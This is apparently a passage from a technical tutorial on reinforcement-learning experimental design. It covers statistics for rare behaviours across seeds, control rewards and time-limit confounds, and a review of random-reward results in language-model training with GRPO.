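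Patterson and colleagues object on these grounds to using the IQM for a single task. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In one task, where the agent has to walk past a cliff, a few agents learned to jump off immediately in every episode. The researchers accept the IQM for its original purpose, which is combining results from many tasks, some trivial and others almost impossible.

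The simplest way to summarise such outcomes is to count the runs in which the behaviour occurred, such as 2 of 10. Each run counts as a single yes or no, regardless of how many test episodes are used to decide.

Small counts leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for 2 failures in 10 runs goes from 2.5% to 56%. If a behaviour has a true rate of p, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing nothing, at 95% confidence:

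p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without the behaviour | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A behaviour that appears in none of five runs could still occur in almost half of all runs. A bootstrap interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because resampling five zeros always gives five zeros and therefore an interval from 0 to 0.

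The formula also shows why the PuddleWorld failures were easy to miss. Patterson and colleagues note that with a failure rate of 5%, ten runs contain no failures 60% of the time. They judged about 20 runs sufficient to show how much DQN varies, but at the same failure rate, 20 runs would still contain no failures 36% of the time.

### Comparing two counts

Researchers can use Fisher's exact test to check whether a behaviour is more common in one arm than in another. Given the total number of runs with the behaviour, the test calculates how often chance alone would divide those runs between the arms at least as unevenly as observed. It does not assume any particular shape of distribution.

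Suppose all three runs with an exploration bonus show some behaviour and none of the three runs without it do. Of the 20 ways to choose three runs from six, two put all three in the same arm, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. With three runs per arm, even a perfect split like this can't reach the usual 5% threshold. With four runs per arm, there are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight, and a perfect split gives p = 2/70 = 0.029.

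| Runs per arm | Runs with the behaviour in each arm | p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 and 0 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 5 and 0 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 4 and 0 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 3 and 0 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 4 and 0 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 8 and 2 | 0.023 |

A few runs can therefore confirm that removing a mechanism makes a near-certain behaviour near-impossible, but not that it eliminates an occasional one. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20% of runs with the mechanism and never without it. With ten runs per arm, the test needs at least five occurrences in the first arm to detect the effect, which happens 3% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 39 runs per arm. As in the power formula for averages, smaller effects take more runs to detect.

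Converting a score into a yes or no also discards information. If walking agents in both experimental conditions cover a continuous range of speeds, counting how many exceed one metre per second is usually less likely to detect a difference than comparing the speeds directly. Counts are best for behaviours that fall into two distinct categories.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against using any significance tests, because a cut-off such as p < 0.05 treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. Patterson and colleagues also prefer intervals, which show the size of an effect. They add that p is often mistaken for the probability that a finding is false, which may be as high as 26% when p = 0.05, according to simulations they cite. These are good reasons to report the counts and an interval for each arm. The exact test is still useful for checking whether an experiment was large enough to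 show an effect.

### Many measures and many chances

An experimenter who compares ten unrelated behaviours at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, is demanding when the outcomes are counts. With five comparisons the threshold is 0.01, and a perfect split needs five runs per arm to pass instead of four. With ten comparisons the threshold is 0.005, and a perfect split needs six runs per arm, which gives p = 0.002.

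Patterson and colleagues recommend making fewer comparisons. For example, a researcher testing a new way of replaying stored experience could add it to two existing algorithms and compare each modified algorithm with its original version. Comparing one modified algorithm with the original version of the other would add a test but provide little information about the new component.

Papers leave out some of the comparisons that researchers make. A researcher might compare algorithms by mean, median and interquartile mean (IQM) at several points in training, then report whichever comparison shows the clearest difference. Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms on the full Atari benchmark depended on which aggregate they used, so this choice can change a conclusion. Measures of behaviour allow even more choice than scores, because researchers have to decide what counts as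 limping or exploiting a loophole, and where to set the cut-off.

Patterson and colleagues list a related mistake, HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), among the field's common errors. In their example, a researcher keeps changing the performance measure or the environment until the new algorithm wins. They recommend writing down the design and the expected outcome before running the experiment.

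Experimenters often discover a behaviour by watching trained agents and could not have named it in advance. Suppose an experimenter notices that four of five walkers trained without the torque penalty drag a foot, while none of five trained with it do. Fisher's test gives p = 0.048, but this value is valid only if foot-dragging was the only behaviour under consideration. The experimenter would also have noticed hopping, twitching or leaning, and any of these might have differed between the groups by chance.

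The solution is to use the first ten runs to form a hypothesis and then test it on new seeds. Before training the new agents, the experimenter would define the behaviour, for example as one foot touching the ground for more than 80% of the time over 100 test episodes with the final weights. The experimenter would also fix the number of runs, the statistical test and how to count agents that never learn to walk. Leaving those agents out could itself create a difference if the torque penalty affects how many fail.

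## Experiments that change the reward or the mechanisms and hold the rest fixed

When new seeds confirm that a behaviour is more common under one reward than another, the experimenter knows that changing the reward made a difference, but not how. The new reward may favour different actions, or the change may have altered the size of the updates, the amount of exploration or the length of the episodes. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by using control rewards and by changing one mechanism at a time. Since 2017, such experiments have shown that behaviour that seems to be driven by the reward can result from the way episodes end, the agent's lack of information about time or the choice of training data.

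### What each control reward tests

| Control reward | What it keeps from the original | What survival of the behaviour rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | That the behaviour needs any reward |
| Constant | Sign and average size | That it needs a reward that varies |
| Random | Sign, average size and spread | That it needs a link between reward and action |
| Sign-flipped | Size and timing | That the reward was drawing the agent towards it |
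| Rescaled | The ranking of policies | That it needs a learning signal of one particular size |
| Same return, different timing | The total for each episode | That it needs reward at particular moments |

A constant reward still favours some behaviours over others unless every episode has the same length. If each step gives a reward of c and the episode lasts T more steps, the discounted return is c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a walker that falls after 10 steps collects 9.6, one that falls after 100 collects 63, and one that never falls collects 100. A constant reward of 1 therefore trains the walker to stay up, while a constant reward of −1 trains it to fall immediately. Random rewards between 0 and 1 act on average like a constant 0.5 with added noise. An experimenter has to draw them from a range centred on zero to remove the incentive to stay up.

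Flipping the sign of the reward has the same complication. If the experimenter flips the walker's whole reward, the health bonus becomes a penalty for staying upright, and the agent will probably learn to fall. Flipping only the forward-speed term avoids this.

Rescaling a reward or changing its timing does not change the best policy, apart from the effects of discounting. If the behaviour changes anyway, the cause lies in the learning process. Henderson and colleagues ran controls of this kind when they tried different reward multipliers on DDPG.

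### Why a null result can mislead

Suppose an experimenter trains the walker with PPO on a reward of zero. The true advantages are all zero, so the estimated advantages consist only of the value network's small prediction errors. Many PPO implementations divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, which scales these errors up to the size of a normal signal. The policy keeps receiving full-sized updates in directions unrelated to the task. Without this step, the updates shrink and the policy stays close to its initial weights.

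If the program has an entropy bonus, that bonus becomes the only consistent influence and makes the torques more random. The walker also keeps falling, so it never collects data on steady walking.

These side effects can hide a real effect of the reward. Suppose walkers trained on zero reward twitch as much as walkers trained on the normal reward. The normal reward might still cause the twitching in the walkers trained on it, because quick, small steps earn forward speed, while the zero-reward walkers might twitch because nothing opposes the entropy bonus.

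It can also be misleading when foot-dragging disappears under zero reward, because those agents may never walk. Experimenters should compare episode lengths, update sizes and policy entropy between the arms, and check that the control agents reach situations where the behaviour could occur. Removing one reward term and scaling up the others to keep the average reward the same size disturbs the rest of training less than removing the whole reward.

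### A time limit that the agent can't see

The walker can't observe how close it is to its 1,000-step limit. The same posture is worth much more early in an episode than just before the limit, so a value network that doesn't receive the time can only learn an average. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) kept the reward fixed and changed how the agent handles such limits.

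In a small grid world, this leads to bad decisions. One goal is worth 50 points and another 20, each move costs 1 point, and an episode lasts three steps. From a square two moves away from the 50-point goal, heading for the goal is worth 47.5 with two or three steps left. With one step left, the agent can't reach the goal and should stay put. An agent that can't observe the time left learns a single value of about 31 for that square, so it heads for the goal even when it can't get there in time.

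Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO with ten seeds on 19 simulated control tasks, both with and without the remaining time as an extra input. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed similarly at first, but plain PPO later stopped improving on tasks such as Walker2D and Humanoid. The difference appeared as the agents became good enough to reach the time limit regularly, as the explanation predicts. With γ = 1, plain PPO often became unstable.

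The clock also changed what the agents did. On Hopper with a 300-step limit, agents that received the time learned to throw themselves forward just before the end to gain distance. Agents without the time didn't learn this, and with γ = 1 they learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. The bonus can't be the whole explanation for standing still, because the agents that jumped had the same bonus, but someone who saw only the motionless Hoppers would probably blame it.

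For tasks where the limit exists only to make training convenient, Pardo and colleagues recommend a different change. The value network's training target becomes

y = r at a real ending, such as a fall
y = r + γv(s′) otherwise, including at the time limit

where v(s′) is the network's own prediction for the next situation. With this change, Hoppers trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours.

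Earlier researchers had found that storing too much past experience can seriously harm learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on one of the original grid worlds with 30 seeds. When they applied the same correction to the handling of the 200-step limit, the amount of stored experience made almost no difference. They tested only one task, using a simple table of values instead of a network, so the result doesn't show that large stores are always harmless.

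### Playing Atari without the score

The signal that an episode has ended can also reveal what the task is. Burda, Edwards and colleagues point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) that an agent can get a high score in Breakout if it receives 1 point for each step it stays alive and nothing for hitting bricks. An experiment that removes the game's score but keeps the end-of-episode signal may therefore leave most of the incentive in place.

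"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" removed both the game's score and the end-of-game signal from training. Curiosity was the only reward, whereas Ali Taïga and colleagues later compared bonuses added to the game's score. The reward was the error in predicting a compressed description of the next screen, as in ICM. The algorithm treated losing the game as an ordinary step that led back to the opening screen. The study trained PPO agents this way in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, generally with three seeds each.

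The compressed description came from either a network trained to infer which action the agent had taken or one with fixed random weights. Agents using the trained network outscored a randomly acting agent on 75% of the Atari games, and agents using the fixed random network did so on 70%. If curiosity had no effect on the score, we would expect them to do so on about half the games.

In Breakout, for example, long rallies leave complicated patterns of bricks that are hard to predict, whereas losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. The reset therefore acted, in effect, as a penalty for dying, and the agents learned to keep the ball in play even though they received neither the score nor a signal that the game had ended.

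This shows that an agent can learn to return the ball without the score. The score may still matter to an agent that receives it. Beating random play is also a low standard, and on Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well on so many games because designers build them to keep leading the player to something new.

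### Imitation rewards that work through their sign

In adversarial imitation learning, the agent's reward comes from a discriminator instead of the task. The discriminator is a network trained to distinguish an expert's recorded actions from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward for actions that resemble the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

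Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that whether the rewards are positive or negative can matter more than what the discriminator has learned. Most programs implicitly give zero reward for everything after an episode ends. An agent that receives positive rewards therefore survives or goes round in circles to keep collecting them, while one that receives negative rewards ends the episode early to avoid more of them.

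The example has two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the moves in both cases, so its D is 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. The expert never moves from 2 back to 1, so D is 0 for that move.

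With natural logarithms, −log(1 − D) gives rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0 for these three moves. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop earns 37% more than the expert's own route, even though the discriminator has correctly identified the wasted move.

A third common reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it is mostly negative at first because the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained agent from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents often responded by ending episodes early instead of learning to imitate.

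They conclude that good performance with a strictly positive reward is hard to attribute to imitation, because the agent can often solve the task with any positive reward. A suitable control would be to train agents on a constant positive reward. If they perform as well as agents trained on the discriminator's reward, the discriminator has not measurably improved performance.

One solution is to let the discriminator learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that the reward can reflect whether the expert's episodes end there. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), the drawback is that this turns a finite task into an endless one and requires extra code around each environment.

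### Good policies from wrong rewards

An online agent collects its own data, so changing its reward also changes the data it learns from. Offline learning avoids this problem because every arm of the experiment can train on the same recorded data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms.

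The table shows scores on Hopper for one of these algorithms, ATAC, averaged over ten seeds. A score of 100 is about expert level. The medium dataset comes from a moderately good policy, while medium-replay contains recordings from many policies.

| Training reward | Random data | Medium data | Medium-replay data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average score in the recordings) | 1.2 | 44.3 | 15.0 |
| None (agent copies the recorded actions) | 3.6 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
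| True reward | 5.6 | 84.8 | 101.5 |
| True reward, falls removed from data | 18.8 | 88.1 | 99.4 |
| Zero | 22.6 | 94.0 | 65.7 |
| Random | 18.4 | 92.3 | 77.2 |
| Sign-flipped | 30.5 | 91.5 | 48.1 |

On the medium data, agents trained to maximise the opposite of the true reward scored higher than agents trained on the true reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithm combined with bias in the data. Offline algorithms such as ATAC rate actions pessimistically when the recordings don't cover their consequences. Hopper recordings end when the figure falls, so an agent has to stay upright to remain in familiar situations for long. In the medium data, an episode's score is also almost proportional to its length.

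The episode lengths fit this explanation. Hoppers in the medium recordings lasted 457 steps on average, but ATAC agents trained on zero reward lasted 999.7 out of a possible 1,000. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives while staying within the data, so the reward hardly matters if every policy that stays within the data is good.

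When the recordings contain several ways to survive, the reward matters again, which is probably why agents trained with the wrong rewards did clearly worse on the medium-replay data. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the agent can't learn from how long it survives. On random HalfCheetah data, another algorithm, CQL, scored 30.7 with the true reward and between −5.4 and 1.0 with the wrong ones.

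Li and colleagues identified and tested a confound in this experiment. They removed the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker2D data in the wrong-reward arms, because otherwise an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. They then trained some agents on the true reward with the falls removed, which is the fairer comparison. On the random Hopper data, this change alone raised ATAC's score from 5.6 to 18.8, so most of the apparent benefit of a zero reward on that dataset came from removing the falls. Li and colleagues describe ATAC's results with and without the falls as similar, but that is true only of the other two columns.

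The confound has the opposite effect for CQL. On the medium Walker2D data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward, 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were removed, and 2.0 with zero reward. Removing the falls was enough to cause the collapse, but without the second condition, CQL would have seemed to depend heavily on the reward.

The true reward also influenced the control arms through tuning. For each dataset and reward, the researchers tried up to four pessimism settings, kept the one with the best true score, and then trained ten new seeds. Choosing among four settings can't explain a jump from 44 to over 90, but it did give these agents some information about the task.

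Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control, which others later applied to language models. They also measure how much the data alone can achieve by dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst of the three wrong-reward results. If 100 is the best possible score, this measure for ATAC is 100/8.5 = 11.8 on the medium data and 100/51.9 = 1.9 on medium-replay.

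### An advantage of memory that was mostly a clock

The time-limit problem arose in *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), an October preprint that compared an LSTM, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, with an MLP, a plain network with no memory. The agent had to pick up a red ball on a small grid but could see only the five-by-five square of cells in front of it. Success on step t earned a reward of 1 − 0.9t/32, and episodes stopped after 32 steps.

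Over 30 seeds, the LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps and the MLP on 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 percentage points (95% interval 20.8 to 29.5). The LSTM was ahead on every seed but one, where they tied. The LSTM was also almost four times as large and could count steps, so either difference could explain some of the gap, though the result would usually count as strong evidence that memory helps.

Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained further agents for 300,000 steps each and tested them on 64 sealed maps, which no agent had seen and were not used until the main analysis was fixed. In the table, an "erased" LSTM has the same structure as a normal one but no memory, because its state is reset to zero before every step. The clock is one extra input, t/32.

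| Agent | Memory | Clock | Parameters | Seeds | Success on sealed maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Yes | No | 11,367 | 20 | 95.0% |
| Wide MLP | No | Yes | 11,399 | 20 | 91.7% |
| Erased LSTM | No | Yes | 11,495 | 10 | 91.5% |
| Small MLP | No | Yes | 2,951 | 10 | 90.7% |
| MLP with last four views | Short | Yes | 11,381 | 10 | 74.2% |
| Erased LSTM | No | No | 11,367 | 20 | 67.0% |
| Wide MLP | No | No | 11,401 | 10 | 65.1% |
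| Small MLP | No | No | 2,919 | 10 | 61.9% |

Erasing the LSTM's state lowered performance by 28.0 points, but that drop alone doesn't show that the agent needs to remember what it has seen. Giving the erased LSTM a clock recovered 24 of the 28 points. The intact LSTM led the wide MLP with a clock by only 3.3 points (interval 0.9 to 6.0), and the plan had set 15 points as the smallest lead that would count as support for memory.

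The MLPs cover all four combinations of small or wide network, with or without the clock. Widening the network added 3.2 points without the clock and 1.0 with it, and neither difference was clearly above zero. Adding the clock gained 26.6 points for the wide network and 28.8 for the small one. The two factors therefore hardly interact, and network size doesn't explain the original gap.

The result for the agent that saw its last four views is harder to interpret. It had the same clock as the wide MLP and more information, but scored 17.5 points lower. Presumably the larger input was harder to learn from in the time available. The agent also trained with a lower learning rate, which had done better in tuning runs on three seeds. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that a short memory is insufficient.

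Reveron-Fonseca tested whether the LSTM keeps track of time by fitting a linear probe, a regression that predicts the step number from the network's state. On maps left out of the fitting, the probe explained 84% of the variance in the step number. It explained 52% when the same network was untrained, because the network's state drifts as inputs arrive. Neither the current view nor the erased LSTM's output gave a useful prediction. These results show that the state contains information about the time, but they don't show whether the agent uses it.

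The agents with added clocks show that knowing the time is enough to do nearly as well as the LSTM. It is less clear how much credit memory deserves, because the study didn't include an LSTM with a clock. Reveron-Fonseca adds width, a clock and recurrent state to the small MLP, in that order, and attributes 9% of the improvement to width, 78% to the clock and 13% to the rest. If recurrent state were added before the clock, it would get most of the credit, since the LSTM already scores 95% without a clock. Memory and the clock behave like substitutes, but measuring their interaction would require the missing LSTM with a clock.

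An LSTM with an exact clock might score above 95%, in which case remembering the scene would be worth more than 3.3 points. The gap looks larger as a ratio of failure rates, since the LSTM failed on 5.0% of episodes and the wide MLP with a clock failed on 8.3%.

It is also unclear why the clock helps. Reveron-Fonseca suggests that it improves the value predictions, because the reward for picking up the ball falls from 0.97 on the first step to 0.10 on the last. But the clock could equally help the policy. Without memory or a clock, an agent chooses from the same action probabilities whenever it sees the same view, so it can easily get stuck in a loop. With a clock, it can turn early in the episode and walk later. Using the clock only for the value predictions would separate these explanations. A constant reward for success, which the preprint lists as untested, might also separate them.

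### Seeds for a score and seeds for a verdict

The first 60 runs of the clock study also show how the required number of seeds depends on the measure. Reveron-Fonseca tested each trained agent again three times on every map and split the results as follows:

y = μ + seed + map + (seed × map) + noise

Here y is the outcome of one test episode and μ is the overall average. The seed term reflects real differences between trained agents, and the map term reflects maps that are hard for all of them. The seed × map term covers maps that suit some agents better than others. The last term is evaluation noise, which arises here because the agent samples its actions at random. For one run tested on M fixed maps, R times each, the variance between runs is

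V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map)/M + σ²(noise)/(MR).

For the small MLP, the three variances were 0.0032, 0.0184 and 0.1313. With 64 maps and one test per map, V is 0.0032 + 0.0003 + 0.0021 = 0.0055 after rounding. Evaluation noise, the last term, accounts for 37% of V.

The gap between the LSTM and the MLP had a variance of about 0.013, or a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, and noise accounted for 25% of that variance. By the sample-size formula for paired seeds, detecting a gap of 10 points requires 11 seeds, or 9 if every agent takes the test three times.

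An exact calculation with a t-test gives about 13 seeds instead of 11. For a 20-point gap, the formula gives only 3 seeds, which is too few for the permutation test in the second half of the study because that test can't produce a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs.

Pairing runs by seed also brought almost no benefit. The scores had standard deviations of 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP, so differences between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of about 12, close to the 11.5 observed for the paired runs.

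A yes-or-no measure needed far more runs. The study counted the task as learned if success on 32 validation maps reached at least 75% at two consecutive checkpoints. 26 of 30 LSTM runs met this threshold, and no MLP run did. But many LSTM agents levelled off only slightly above 75%, and with 32 maps the noise in a single test is about 5 points. Retesting the same saved agents changed the yes-or-no result for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs.

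Noise accounted for 76% of the variance in this verdict. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task would take 93 paired seeds, or 46 with three tests per checkpoint.

More seeds don't help with claims about new maps. For the small MLP, the map variance was 0.0911, so a sample of 64 maps leaves an uncertainty of about ±7 points even with unlimited seeds.

### Crossing memory, exploration and reward

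The clock study varied the network and its inputs but kept the reward fixed. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, also varied the reward. They trained PPO with five kinds of memory network and one network without memory. They trained each network without an exploration bonus and with each of two bonuses, using ten seeds per combination.

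In one task, MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, so it has to remember where the path goes. The researchers used four rewards:

- The sparse reward pays 1 point for reaching the end.
- The penalty version also charges 1/128 of a point for each wrong step.
- The aligned version also pays 0.1 points for progress along the path.
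- The distractor version also pays 0.1/128 of a point for returning to known squares.

The table shows success rates without a bonus and then with E3B, a bonus for observations unlike those seen earlier in the same episode.

| Network | Sparse | Penalty | Aligned | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 0% → 17% | 31% → 18% | 3% → 18% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% → 34% | 0% → 31% | 44% → 31% | 2% → 34% |
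| RetNet | 16% → 56% | 0% → 55% | 75% → 61% | 7% → 55% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 0% → 58% | 67% → 65% | 2% → 62% |
| No memory | 6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 1% → 0% |

With the sparse reward, the E3B bonus added 46 points for GatedDeltaNet and 4 for GRU. This 42-point interaction is far larger than the spread between seeds. A researcher who ablated the bonus on only one architecture would have concluded that it was almost worthless if they had used GRU, or essential if they had used GatedDeltaNet. With the aligned reward, the bonus lowered GRU's success rate and made little difference to GatedDeltaNet's.

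The penalty column shows that adding or removing a small reward term can make a behaviour disappear by stopping the agent from exploring, even though the behaviour would still earn the most reward. An agent that knows the path never incurs the penalty, so the best policy is the same as before. Yet without a bonus, no network succeeded. The agents learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe until time ran out.

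The second bonus, NovelD, added only 0.3 times as much reward as the penalty subtracted, while E3B added 2.6 times as much. Both restored GatedDeltaNet to almost the same success rate (59% and 58%), so the bonus doesn't have to exceed the penalty.

Malegaonkar and colleagues infer from the aligned and distractor rewards that which behaviour is rewarded matters more than how often it is rewarded. The comparison does not fully isolate this effect. The researchers had to make the distractor reward 128 times smaller than the aligned one to keep the best policy unchanged. The distractor also rewards agents for revisiting states, which discourages exploration. A small random reward given equally often would have been a more neutral control.

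The ranking of the networks reversed in the MemoryS13 task, where the agent has to look at an object near the start and remember it at a junction. Guessing at the junction succeeds half the time. The E3B bonus raised the success rate of GRU from 50% to 92% and that of LSTM from 50% to 98%. Mamba-2 already reached 86% without a bonus and didn't improve with E3B. Any of these networks can easily remember one object, so the bonus mainly helped those that hadn't learned to look.

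The third task tests reward timing. The agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order. One version gives a tenth of a point for each correct symbol, and the other gives the same total at the end. Without a bonus, GRU succeeded 91% of the time in the first version and 90% in the second, LSTM 91% in both, and GatedDeltaNet 35% and 33%. Timing made no detectable difference, but the delay was at most nine steps, over which discounting removes less than 9% of a reward's value. The result is therefore little evidence about rewards that arrive hundreds of steps late.

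All the networks shared one set of hyperparameters. Changing the weight of the bonus didn't fix GRU's poor performance on MysteryPath, but a different learning rate might have, so some of the differences between networks could come from tuning.

### Which controls to run first

These experiments suggest starting with checks that need no new training, and then running the controls that affect how later results should be read.

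1. Test the saved agents again. If the behaviour comes and goes in the same agent, as the verdict did for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs, the experimenter needs a better measure before training anything else.

2. Check how episodes end and what the agent can learn from it. This comes before any control reward, because constant or random rewards encourage survival when episodes can end early. If the control requires a change to the endings or the data, another arm should make the same change with the true reward. That arm is what exposed the real cause of CQL's collapse.

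3. Train on a constant reward with the same sign and average size as the original. If the behaviour survives, it doesn't depend on which actions the reward favours, and there is no need to test individual reward terms. A zero reward can then show whether the pressure to survive was responsible.

4. If the behaviour disappears, check that the control agents could have shown it. The agents on MysteryPath that stayed on safe squares couldn't have shown whether they could remember a path. Rescaled rewards can rule out the size of the learning signal, and adding an exploration bonus can reveal whether the agents had merely stopped exploring. Only then is it worth removing or flipping single terms.

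5. Give a simpler agent the suspected ingredient. Erasing the LSTM's state showed that the agent needed its state, but it took an MLP with a clock to show that most of the benefit was available without memory.

6. Cross the factors that still matter. For the clock study, this would mean adding the LSTM with a clock.

7. Repeat the deciding comparison with new seeds and new test conditions, after fixing the smallest difference that would support the claim. In the clock study, the LSTM's remaining lead was statistically significant at 3.3 points, and only the 15-point threshold set in advance prevented it from counting as a success for memory.

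## Random rewards in language-model training, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 researchers tried random rewards, already used as a control in simulated tasks, on language models learning mathematics. One widely used model improved almost as much with random rewards as with rewards for correct answers, and researchers still disagree about why.

### Rewards from an automatic answer check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model answers questions and a program checks its answers, for example by comparing the final number with an answer key. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each action is writing a token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token.

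A popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It has no value network. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each one with the rest of the group. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and GRPO changes the tokens' probabilities using PPO's clipped objective.

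If all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model. A constant reward, which can train a walker to stay upright, therefore produces no learning under GRPO.

### Why coin flips should teach nothing

Now let a coin flip decide each reward. The advantages in a group still sum to zero, and the coin treats all answers alike, so each answer's advantage is zero on average. Because the advantage A doesn't depend on what the answer contains, the average first-order update without clipping is

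E[A ∇log π] = E[A] × E[∇log π] = 0.

It doesn't matter if most of the model's answers are correct, because most of the rewarded answers and most of the penalised ones will then be correct.

A single update isn't zero, though. If eight coin flips land heads and eight land tails, the advantages are +1 and −1, so each update pushes the model in an arbitrary direction. One run can therefore drift far from its starting point, but the average over many seeds should stay flat.

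Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty answer checks and reached the same prediction by another route. If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, it multiplies the useful signal by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

For a coin flip, both shares are 0.5 and J is 0, so training should cause drift without learning. Some experiments in the review fit this prediction. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, close to the 76% it reached without reversals. The model learned nothing when they reversed the rewards on half the questions.

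### A gain of 21 points

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen2.5 model with extra training in mathematics. They changed only the reward and tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It scored 49.4% before GRPO training.

| Reward of 1 for | Change after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | +27.1 |
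| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Heads on a coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 |

Random rewards also produced gains of 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1% instead of 50%, although the speed of improvement varied. When the chance was zero, the model didn't change. Each step used 16 answers to each of 64 questions, so even a 0.1% chance meant about one rewarded answer per step, and the normalisation gave that answer an advantage of 3.9.

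Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues report that even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models made clear gains only with non-random rewards.

They traced part of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Coin-flip training raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

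To test whether writing code helps, the researchers took models that had not yet had this training and made them begin every answer with a sentence announcing a Python solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. More code therefore helps one model and harms a closely related one, which would explain why the same training affects them differently.

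Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from the box reward disappeared, but the same restriction on the wrong-answer reward left its MATH-500 gain intact. Rewarding answers that didn't repeat themselves also helped, so the model apparently had several useful behaviours that training could strengthen.

### A low starting score

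The 21-point gain also depends on an unusually low starting score. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on the untrained model and got scores from 49.4%, with the default prompt, to 68.8%, with a passage of Latin placeholder text. The coin-flip model reached 70.8%, two points above the untrained model's best score.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a similar problem with the chat template, the text that marks where a user's message ends and the reply begins. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had learned from ordinary text without these markers, and adding them lowered its score substantially. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template.

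Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

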